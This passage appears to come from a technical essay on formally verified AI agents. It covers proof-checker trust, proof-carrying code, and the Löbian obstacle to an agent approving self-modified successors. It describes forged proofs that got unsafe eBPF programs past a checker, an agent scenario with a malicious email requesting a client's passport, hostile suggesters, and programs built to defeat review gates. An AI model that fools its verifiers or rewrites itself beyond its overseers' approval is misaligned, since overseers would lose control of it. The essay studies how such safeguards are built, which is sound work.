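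With ∞, the types include an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any set is big enough to hold them all, so axiom I supplies one. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so the axiom is a much weaker assumption than the strongly inaccessible cardinal that Fallenstein and Kumar needed.

Kumar and colleagues similarly made the assumption a condition of their theorem. They proved that the kernel's theorems are true if there is a suitable universe of sets that includes an infinite set. HOL4 can't prove that such a universe exists, again because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

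These results won't persuade anyone who doubts set theory, but few people do. People more often doubt the code, and the proofs are informative about the code even when they leave out an axiom. Harrison points out that the renaming bugs led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the logic without that axiom would have exposed them.

### Is it the theorem we meant?

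Pollack separates two questions that a reader should ask about a machine-checked proof, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can check whether the proof follows the rules, but not whether the formal sentence means what we think it means, because our understanding of the claim is not a formal object.

This takes much less reading than the proof does. A reader has to understand the logic, the final statement, any assumptions, and the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas, since the checker has verified them. But the reader also has to trust the software that displays the statement, because the kernel works on a data structure that must be converted to text for people to read. Pollack says that discussions of LCF-style provers often overlook this step. If the software swapped the two sides of an inequality,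 a reader could believe the opposite of what the kernel had proved, even if the kernel worked perfectly.

A correctly displayed statement can still guarantee less than it seems to. Lean describes how an AI converted zlib, a data compression library, from C to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is no larger than a given limit. This guarantee is useful, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form without compressing anything.

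A suggester-verifier agent constructs a new target theorem for every proposal, and no human reads it. The designers therefore have to work out in advance what these theorems will mean, by studying the definition of EU and the code that constructs them.

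## What does proof-carrying code share with the design?

Proof-carrying code applies the same division of trust to ordinary software. A program from an untrusted source arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, and the computer checks the proof before running it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a system of this kind 18 years before Fallenstein and Soares described their agent.

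Early work on proof-carrying code dealt with programs that run inside the core of an operating system. (Programmers also call this core a kernel, but it is unrelated to a theorem prover's kernel.) One example is a packet filter, which decides whether each packet of data arriving from a network should go to an application. A filter runs faster inside the core, but a faulty or malicious program there could overwrite any part of the computer's memory.

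### How a program carries its proof

Necula and Lee's method has five steps:

1. The host, which is the system that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. This contains rules of proof, a precondition that the host promises to meet whenever it starts the program, and a procedure that turns any program into a verification condition. If this sentence is true, the program is safe.
2. The producer writes a program, computes its verification condition and proves it.
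3. The producer sends the program and the proof in one file.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the program it received, and checks that the proof proves exactly that sentence.
5. If so, the host can run the program any number of times without further safety checks. Otherwise it refuses the program.

In Necula and Lee's main example, the host keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. The following program adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it:

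```
1  read the data
2  read the tag
3  add 1 to the copy of the data
4  if the tag is 0, go to line 6
5  write the copy back to the table
6  return
```

The procedure for computing the verification condition starts at the last line and works backwards. Returning requires nothing. Line 5 requires the data to be writable, and line 4 weakens this to "if the tag is not 0, the data is writable". Line 3 adds no requirement, because it changes only a copy. Lines 1 and 2 require the tag and the data to be readable. The verification condition is that all these requirements follow from the precondition, whatever the memory contains at the start.

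They follow here because the precondition grants exactly these permissions. If a malicious producer removes line 4, however, the program requires the data to be writable whatever the tag is. This does not follow from the precondition, so the producer cannot prove it if the rules of proof are sound.

Proofs about real machine code must account for the processor's arithmetic. Necula and Lee's version of this program finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and later subtracting 8. On a 64-bit processor, numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so this returns the original address only if it was between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. The precondition must therefore state that the address is in this range.

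Necula and Lee justify leaving out run-time checks by describing an imaginary processor that checks each memory access and stops before any forbidden one. They prove that a program with a provable verification condition never makes this processor stop. The real processor runs such a program in the same way without the checks, because they would always have succeeded.

The host does not need to know who wrote the program. A digital signature would identify the sender but would not show that the program is safe. If someone alters the program on the way, its verification condition will usually change and the proof will no longer be valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is safe too.

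### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in machine language for the DEC Alpha processor. The filters could read the packet and a small scratch area of memory but write only to the scratch area.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of program and proof file | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets that use the Internet Protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
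| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the programs. When the prover needed no help, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network and compared them with three other ways of making filters safe. The standard Berkeley Packet Filter, which used an interpreter to check the filter's actions as it ran, was about 10 times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters made safe by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code, even though the experimenters had relaxed the checks and let those filters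 read past the end of a packet. Filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3 were also slower.

Checking a proof takes longer than starting a filter by the other methods, so the proof-carrying filter has to make up the extra time as it processes packets. The TCP filter had done so after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

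These results are for four short programs without loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time around the loop. They considered finding such invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs for general programs. They warned that proofs could grow exponentially with the length of the program, although this had not happened in their examples.

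A producer who can't prove that a program is safe can add a run-time check, such as a test that an address is in range. The check makes the program slower but easier to prove safe. A suggester could similarly propose a more cautious action because its proof is easier.

### Who checks the checker?

Necula and Lee's proof checker is about five pages of C code. However, the host must also trust the procedure that computes the verification condition. If this procedure failed to require permission for some kind of memory access, the checker could accept a valid proof for a dangerous program.

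Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, asked "who will verify the verifier itself" and proposed using the fewest possible axioms and the simplest possible checker. His version defines in logic what each machine instruction does and what it means for a program to be safe, and the producer has to prove directly that the program meets this definition. The producer can still use a procedure like Necula and Lee's to find the proof, but the host no longer relies on that procedure. Earlier systems took rules about data types as axioms. In his, they are theorems to be proved, so the proofs are more complicated but there is less to trust.

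In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues reduced the trusted base (the logic, the definition of safety and the proof checker) to less than 2,700 lines, about a tenth of the size in other proof-carrying systems.

The suggester-verifier agent resembles Appel's version because its verifier only fills in a fixed sentence about EU. The definition of EU corresponds to Appel's definitions of safety and machine instructions.

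Work on Linux shows what can go wrong with an unverified checker. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter, and analyzes each program first. The analysis is fairly crude. For example, suppose a program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer and then writes up to 800 − n more. The total can never exceed 800, but the analyzer considers the two amounts separately. It concludes that each could be 800, so the total might reach 1,600, and rejects the program.

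Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed changes to Linux that would let an untrusted program outside the core prove the missing fact, so the core only has to check the proof. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in this system's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. The checker used some false rules of algebra, and it accepted the supplied conclusions of some proof steps without checking them. *Keel* showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted.

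They replaced it with Keel, a checker whose C code they proved correct in Lean. Keel rejects the forged proofs and is 1.3 times as fast overall. Of 1,891 proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker rejected. They also proved that Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input, so an attacker cannot stall the system with a proof that takes too long to check. Cai and colleagues still have to trust the C compiler and the part of Linux that constructs the statement to be proved. That part of Linux corresponds to the procedure that Appel removed.

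### From safe code to good actions

The parts of the two designs match closely:

| Proof-carrying code | Suggester-verifier agent |
|---|---|
| The producer sends a program and a proof | The suggester proposes an action and a proof |
| The host computes the verification condition from the program | The verifier constructs the target theorem from the observation and the two actions |
| The host checks the proof | The verifier checks the proof |
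| The host refuses a program without a valid proof | The agent takes the fallback action |

But the agent has to prove something much harder than memory safety. Memory safety is a property of how a program behaves inside a computer, and the processor's designers have specified what every instruction does. The agent's theorem is about the consequences of an action in the world, and nobody has a comparable specification for those.

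Memory safety also doesn't cover whether the program is useful. A packet filter that rejects every packet is safe, so the host would accept it, though whoever installed it would soon notice and replace it. The agent's target theorem has to cover usefulness too, since it compares the whole value of the proposed action with that of the default.

The host can also refuse more easily than an agent can. An operating system can reject a packet filter and keep running as before, while an agent in the middle of a task may have no equally harmless option.

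### Proofs for AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to ask AI systems for proofs about things other than memory. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models design controllers for a spacecraft, which are rules that set its thrust based on position and velocity. In one task, the spacecraft had to travel the last meter or so to a docking target without exceeding a speed limit.

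Each controller came with a certificate, a function V that measures how far the spacecraft is from being at rest at the target. The checker used exact fractions to confirm that V shrinks every second to at most a fixed fraction ρ of its previous value, so after n seconds it is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. One typical design had ρ = 0.772, which reduces V to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value in 38 seconds, enough to prove that the spacecraft would have docked by then. For the best run of each method, the researchers also produced a proof in Lean.

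Over 20 runs, the median guaranteed docking time was 38 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.5 with GPT-6 Astra. The best standard method without a language model achieved 52 seconds, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b achieved 95. But when the researchers wrote a conventional optimizer that also chose its certificates to shorten the guaranteed time, it achieved 40. So most of the two best models' advantage seems to have come from choosing better certificates, which conventional software could also do.

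Another of their experiments is more informative about how to build a suggester. It used random changes instead of a language model, and ranked designs by their performance in simulation. When the search reserved half the places among each generation's survivors for designs with valid certificates, 515 of 10,120 new designs had one, compared with none in a second search without this rule. The researchers looked for new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the second search that had passed a basic stability test, and found them for only two. A suggester that first looks for the best action and only then tries to prove it may therefore do badly, so it should probably look for provable actions from the start.

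The theorems apply only to the model of the spacecraft. In the main docking comparison, the model had no limit on the thrusters' force. Jain and colleagues later added a limit and proved results for the best docking design from all but one of the methods, but they did not rerun the comparison with the limit.

These proofs cover a controller before anyone uses it, whereas the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for every operation an agent requests. In their example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model that both parties chose in advance. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. It asks for a rating and gets 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer, so it books another hotel with a rating of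 8. Later, an email tells the agent to send the client's passport to an outside address. The agent tries, but the request fails because the contract allows only the consulate to receive the passport.

The checking system blocks these requests without detecting the conflict of interest or the malicious email. However, the session is invented and its proofs are schematic. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their general theorems in Lean but have not measured how often real agents could find the proofs in time.

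### The host stays the same

In proof-carrying code, the host approves programs that run under its control, but never a replacement for itself. The same is true of recent software from Amazon, which lets agents keep adding tools but leaves the system that checks them in place. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can turn a series of steps it often repeats into a new tool, written as a Lean program. The program's type lists the permissions it needs, and the system accepts the program only if it passes the type checker and the agent already has those permissions. The researchers proved that an accepted program directly names only approved building blocks.

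Necula and Lee came closer to replacing the host's own standards when they suggested, as future work, that a producer might propose a new safety policy, including new rules of proof. The host would accept the policy if it could establish that the policy guaranteed some basic kind of safety. To accept new rules, a host would have to establish that whatever they prove about a program's safety is true. This may be manageable if the new rules are much weaker than the host's own, just as HOL can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. But an agent that builds a successor like itself has to approve a new verifier whose rules are as strong as its own.

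## Why can the agent not simply approve a successor like itself?

Anyone who believes that the theory T is sound has a short argument that a suggester-verifier agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. An agent that wants to build a successor of the same design would like to use this argument too. Fallenstein and Soares tried to write it as a formal proof in T, but one of the steps cannot be carried out in T.

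### The proof the agent would like to give

Suppose the greenhouse agent can replace its suggester with a faster one. It has observed o, and action a would install a successor, a new program that will make the next observation o′ and choose the next action a′. The successor has its own suggester, fallback policy (fallback′) and theory T′. Installing it is an action like any other, so the agent needs a proof in T of the usual target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

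Fallenstein and Soares derive this from three conditions:

- Installation: T proves that action a really puts the successor in charge. In symbols, EU(o, a) = P(∗) · E∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, successor(o′)), where the sum runs over all possible next observations. P(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of then taking a′. The star stands for the case where something interferes and the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way, and E∗ is the expected utility in that case.
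- Fallback: T proves that the outcome would be good enough even if the successor only ever followed its own fallback policy. In symbols, P(∗) · E∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).
- Reflection: T proves that whatever T′ proves is true. For every formula φ(n), T proves "for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

Here are some numbers for the fallback condition:

| What happens next | Probability | Expected utility if the successor follows its fallback |
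|---|---|---|
| A mild night | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A cold night | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| The installation fails | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The total is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.51, and the old fallback is worth 0.50, so the condition holds. The agent still has to show that the successor's actual choices will be worth at least 0.60 on a mild night and 0.40 on a cold one. The proof goes like this:

1. The agent inspects the successor's code. It finds that after any observation o′, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which its verifier has accepted a proof in T′. So T proves that either successor(o′) = fallback′(o′), or T′ proves "EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′))".
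2. If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of this inequality are equal. If it acts on a proof, the reflection condition lets T pass from "T′ proves the inequality" to the inequality itself. Either way, T proves EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).
3. T multiplies each inequality by P(o′), adds them up and adds P(∗) · E∗ to both sides. By the installation condition, the left side is then EU(o, a). By the fallback condition, the right side is at least EU(o, fallback(o)). This gives the target theorem.

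The installation and fallback conditions are claims about the world. Proving them may be very hard in practice, but it is logically possible. Soares gives the example of Botworld, a simulated grid of squares where robots can build and program other robots. An agent that knows Botworld's rules well enough can prove that a robot it programs will run the intended program. He adds that the successor's code may differ from the parent's, as long as T proves that the successor acts only on its fallback policy or on proofs.

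The reflection condition concerns only T and T′. It fails when the successor uses the same theory as its parent, which is the most natural case.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Hugo Löb published his theorem in 1955, in answer to a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. As before, □φ means "φ is provable in T". The theorem applies to any theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic:

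If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

According to Löb's theorem, T can prove that any proof of a sentence in T would be reliable only if T already proves that sentence. So if T can't settle a sentence, it can't even prove that a proof of it would be reliable.

The argument for the theorem needs four facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because T can verify that a given list of lines is a proof.
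- T proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B. One more use of modus ponens joins the two proofs.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A. This is the first fact, carried out inside T.
- There is a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to "if □L, then φ". Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct such sentences.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives an everyday sentence like L: "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2." The proof takes ten lines, each of which T can prove:

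1. If □φ, then φ. (assumption)
2. L is equivalent to "if □L, then φ". (choice of L)
3. If □L, then □(if □L, then φ). (from 2)
4. If □L and □□L, then □φ. (from 3)
5. If □L, then □□L. (third fact)
6. If □L, then □φ. (from 4 and 5)
7. If □L, then φ. (from 1 and 6)
8. L. (from 2 and 7)
9. □L. (from 8, by the first fact)
10. φ. (from 7 and 9)

Lines 2 to 6 hold for every sentence φ, including false ones. The assumption in line 1 is not used until line 7, and from there φ follows in three steps.

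If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption means that T proves no contradiction. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### What happens if the agent trusts its own theory

Designers could still insist on the reflection condition with T′ = T. Fallenstein and Soares note that such a theory exists. It extends ZFC with axioms stating that whatever the extended theory proves is true, using the same kind of self-reference that produced L.

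Now let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality that the successor has to prove before it takes action a′:

EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′))

The reflection condition requires T to prove "if □φ(o′, a′), then φ(o′, a′)" for every observation and every action. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ(o′, a′) for all of them. This means T proves that no action is ever worse than the successor's fallback, so the fallback is the worst possible policy.

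In the greenhouse, T would prove that turning off the heater on a freezing night is at least as good as leaving it on. The agent would have its proof that the successor is safe, but the successor's suggester could get the verifier to accept any action.

Restricting the new axioms to target theorems doesn't help, even though the agent needs them for nothing else. Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, so T would still prove every target theorem. If T could also prove by ordinary means that some action is worse than the fallback, T would be inconsistent.

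If T and T′ are both ordinary ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, the reflection condition fails. The agent then can't complete step 2, so it rejects a successor whose only difference is a faster suggester, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The difficulty arises even when the agent doesn't change itself. In the 2014 model, an agent that leaves its code alone has also chosen what will act next, so it can't use this argument to justify trusting its own future decisions either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly argues that an agent considering rewriting itself can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

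### Why a simpler verifier is no help

The design depends on a verifier small enough for people to understand, but even a very simple verifier would not solve this problem. The agent can already establish every fact that Step 1 uses by reading the verifier's code. Suppose the successor's verifier were a fully verified program like the Candle theorem prover. The agent would then know for certain that the successor acts only on valid proofs in T. It would still have to infer "this action is good enough" from "T proves that this action is good enough", and no fact about the code justifies that inference.

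If the successor showed its parent a particular proof in T, the parent could check it and use it as its own. But the parent lacks a general statement about proofs it hasn't seen. If there are only finitely many possible observations, the parent could in principle get around this by running the successor's suggester on each one in advance and combining the proofs. But then the parent would be doing all of the successor's thinking itself, which the Vingean principle rules out when the successor is smarter.

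The people who built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its exact moves. According to *Vingean reflection*, they had good reason to believe that it was searching for winning moves, because they understood how it searched. To have the same kind of confidence in a successor that acts on proofs, the agent must believe that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions.

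#### A limit on the length of proofs

Real agents have limited time, so they only deal with proofs up to some length. For any fixed limit, T can prove "if φ has a proof shorter than the limit, then φ". One such proof goes through every string shorter than the limit. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none is, then the "if" part is false. But there are far too many strings for anyone to write this proof down.

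A bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch published in 2019, is an obstacle to any short, general argument for approving such a successor. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem holds under a weaker assumption about how long a theory's proofs about its own proofs have to be. Roughly, suppose a theory proves, for all large limits k, that if φ(k) has a proof within a suitable limit, then φ(k) is true. Then, for all large enough k, the theory has a proof of φ(k) of length at most k.

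The result is helpful in that paper, which concerns a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, and bounded Löb guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate. The same mechanism is a problem for a suggester-verifier agent, because if T had a short general argument that its proofs of target theorems are reliable, it would also have fairly short proofs that terrible actions are good enough.

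#### Believing in soundness from outside

The designers believe that T is sound without proving it in T, so perhaps the agent could do the same. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* debated a proposal of this kind, in which the agent would write its proofs in a logic L and hold the belief that L is sound outside L. One commenter objected that L and this belief together form a new system L′. The agent could then trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its own reasons for trusting L, so it still couldn't trust itself. The reply was that the successor doesn't need the extra belief, because the parent only has to trust proofs in L.

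The reply seems correct for a single successor. But a successor without the extra belief can't use this argument to approve a successor of its own, so the agent would have created something less able to improve itself than the agent was.

### The button that nobody presses

Trusting successors too much leads to a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

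The agent reasons, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way, it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." At the next step, the agent is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

This is easy to put into the suggester-verifier model. There is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out:

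- EU(press) = 1.
- EU(wait) = EU(whatever the agent does at the next step).
- The fallback action is to press.

The suggester proposes waiting, so it must prove EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), which means EU(wait) ≥ 1. Suppose T satisfies the reflection condition for itself. The code shows that at the next step the agent will either press or wait. If it presses, EU(wait) is 1. If it waits, its verifier must have accepted a proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1, and by reflection EU(wait) is at least 1. So EU(wait) ≥ 1 in both cases, the proof is valid, and the agent waits.

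The mistake is in the second case. If the agent always waits, the definition of EU(wait) reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true of any number. The right value is 0, because nobody ever presses the button. The proof arrives at 1 only by assuming that a later proof will be correct, and that later proof relies on a still later one.

A consistent but unsound theory can lead an agent into this trap, because no finite wait can refute the claim that somebody will press the button eventually. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. But Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories are unsound.

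According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without any reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and put tasks off forever.

The paradox depends on endless time and an agent that doesn't mind delay. With a deadline, the agent has to press the button at the last step if nobody has done so before, and it can work this out without trusting any proof it hasn't seen. The example is a useful test even though nobody expects a real AI system to stand in front of a button forever. Waiting is clearly the wrong choice here, so if a way of reasoning about successors leads an agent to wait, we have little reason to rely on that reasoning in cases too complicated for us to check.

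An agent that uses plain ZFC passes the test. ZFC can't prove that its own theorems are true, so the suggester's argument for waiting fails, and the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The same refusal stops the agent from making a harmless upgrade and from putting off its task. A remedy must therefore let the agent approve more successors without letting it approve one that would keep putting off the task.

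### Does the trouble depend on formal proof?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend heavily on the details of how formal proofs work, but Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems in other kinds of agents. They point out that the agent's own version of the button argument hardly mentions formal proof. It only requires the agent to trust its successor's reasoning enough.

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented as a fundamentally new approach. Fallenstein later found that their system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof. This shows that moving from certainty to probability is not enough by itself, though it doesn't show that every alternative fails.

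Ahrenbach comes to a similar conclusion about logics of belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. Read □φ as "the agent believes φ". The proof of Löb's theorem still works if the agent meets four conditions:

- It can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes A and believes "if A, then B", it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
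- It believes every theorem of the logic.

The most common logic of belief includes all of these except the self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach argues that a model of humanlike agents has to allow those too. The logic also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. From this axiom, the agent can conclude "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true", because the "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out, so the logic is inconsistent.

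These are strong idealizations, however. People don't believe every theorem of logic, and they are often wrong about what they believe. Ahrenbach's result is a warning to anyone who designs a perfectly logical agent, but we can conclude little from it about a reasoner that makes rough estimates. Ahrenbach himself avoids the problem by weakening the axioms.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a result about self-reference that isn't about formal proofs. It applies to any automatic gate, such as a test suite, a reward model or an AI reviewer, that always returns an answer on whether to replace program p with program q. They construct a q that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else. This is true even if the gate can use randomness and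 give the wrong answer up to a third of the time. They checked the main theorems in Lean.

This result is tolerable for a suggester-verifier agent because its design doesn't guarantee that it will accept every improvement. It would reject q and lose any benefit q offered. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because q is built to defeat the gate, while the obstacle makes the agent reject even a cooperative successor that uses the same theory, pursues the same goal and has an equally good fallback.

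### Is the obstacle an artefact?

Many readers of these arguments conclude instead that nobody should ask for a proof. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggested that the obstacle may be a problem with MIRI's framework rather than a fundamental property of computational agents.

Paul Christiano gives the fullest version of this objection in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argues that the value of a world containing a given successor is one more uncertain quantity to estimate, and that an agent as good as people at estimating things will not systematically get it wrong. People have no axiom that their own reasoning is sound. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it, and treat their own past judgments much like the opinions of wise colleagues, as evidence, which new considerations can override. On this view, techniques for approving successors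 are of little use unless they improve the agent's predictions.

Christiano also doubts that self-improvement calls for the extreme reliability of formal proof. He thinks an AI rewriting itself tens of times is more realistic than the usual worry of billions of rewrites, where even a tiny risk per change would add up. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it can do the design work so much better that the earlier work is obsolete. Older versions could also watch newer ones and catch mistakes.

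Fallenstein replied in *Trustworthy automated philosophy* and accepted much of this, agreeing that a realistic AI system would have to reason under uncertainty, even about mathematics, and that a plan with a few dozen careful improvements might work if the first system were good enough. But Fallenstein expected such a system to use something very like formal proof for steps where a mistake would be catastrophic. For example, it might choose a database's algorithms by informal judgment, then carefully verify that the code does what it should.

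Fallenstein's main worry was about the limits of testing. We can give a system fifty theorems to prove and have experts review the results, but we can't watch a hundred runs of large-scale self-improvement and count how many go well. A system's judgment might also fail in situations that no test covered. Proofs are valuable because they can cover cases that nobody has tried. Fallenstein added that suggester-verifier agents go some way towards giving us confidence in such cases, but are "not a solution to the real problem".

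Later work has mostly moved away from asking for a full proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as a real limit on what a self-improving system can certify, and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski instead asks which of its own properties an agent has no motive to change over time. This question is about the agent's preferences and doesn't require the agent to prove anything about its successor's theory.

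Christiano's objection is convincing as a claim about AI in general, since Löb's theorem doesn't stop a system from improving itself and nothing forces a designer to require proof. But it is much weaker as a defence of the suggester-verifier design. The suggester in that design may be hostile, and the designers can ignore this only because a valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it. If the agent relied on estimates instead, a hostile suggester could look for successors whose value the agent overestimates. The agent would therefore have to trust its suggester to some extent, or else be very sure that its estimates stay reliable when a suggester is looking for their errors.

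## How can an agent approve successors all the same?

The agent cannot infer "this action is good enough" from "the successor has a proof that this action is good enough". Some remedies give the agent a theory in which it can make this inference, at least for some successors or statements. Others let it approve a successor without making the inference.

### Using a weaker theory each time

A larger theory can include a smaller theory's reflection principle as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares use this to build a ladder of theories, starting from ZFC:

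- T0 is ZFC.
- T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true.
- T2 is T1 plus axioms stating that whatever T1 proves is true, and so on.

Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because the new axioms of each theory are only about proofs in the theory below it. An agent that uses T7 can therefore approve a successor that uses T6. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, and it cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

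The extra axioms are modest. Anyone who accepts that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, as Fallenstein and Kumar did for HOL, can prove that every theory on the ladder is consistent.

Designers could start the agent higher up, at T100. That would cover the tens of rewrites Christiano considers realistic, but rewrites aren't the only actions that can use up rungs. In the 2014 model, every action leaves some successor in charge, even if its code is unchanged. The agent has to move down a rung whenever the case for an action relies on the proofs of whatever acts next. A greenhouse agent that made one such decision each night would use up T100 in 100 nights.

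Combining the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and all the rest into a single stronger theory, as Turing and Feferman did with similar sequences, does not help either. An agent that uses this theory still has to choose one of the theories in the sequence for its successor, and from there only finitely many steps down remain.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, T7 can prove that T6 is consistent, but T6 cannot. Losing this proof is unlikely to matter in a greenhouse, but it is odd for self-improvement to weaken the agent's mathematics at every step.

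### A sequence that never runs out

Fallenstein, working with Paul Christiano, found an endless sequence of theories, R0, R1, R2 and so on, in which each theory can justify some reliance on the next. Each Rn consists of ordinary arithmetic and one extra axiom: "If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the next theory is consistent." For any particular n, arithmetic can prove by decoding n that it encodes no such proof, so Rn proves that the next theory is consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent, and this gap keeps the theories from being inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, all the theories are sound. Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough to rely on it for statements of the form "for all k, a checkable property holds", such as "the greenhouse stays above freezing on every night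 k". If that statement were false, it would fail on some particular night, and the next theory could prove the failure by calculation, so it could not also prove the statement without being inconsistent.

A comparison of expected utilities does not have this form if it involves two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it so that it does. They assume that utility arrives in steps, that each step has a value between 0 and 1, and that later steps have smaller weights. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the default action earns 0.5 at every step. After any number of steps, the most a proposal could be worth in total is what it has earned so far plus all the remaining weight. We compare this ceiling with what the default has already earned.

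| Steps counted | Ceiling for a proposal that earns 0.8 a step | Ceiling for a proposal that earns 0.4 a step | Earned so far by the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.550 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.475 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.438 | 0.469 |

For instance, the better proposal's total after three steps is 0.8 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.7. The remaining steps have a combined weight of 0.125, so its total cannot exceed 0.825.

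The target theorem now states that the ceiling is never below what the default has earned, however many steps we count for each. This "for all" statement about finite calculations is equivalent to the original comparison. The better proposal passes every time, since its ceiling approaches 0.8 while the default's earnings approach 0.5. The worse one fails in the fourth row, because 0.438 is less than 0.469. Every false target theorem has a finite counterexample like this.

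An agent can use these theories to approve successors indefinitely, and because the theories are sound, it cannot fall into the procrastination paradox. However, its designers must define the utility of each step with a computable function, which the original model did not require. The agent also can't use some proofs that ZFC allows, because the theories extend arithmetic instead of set theory.

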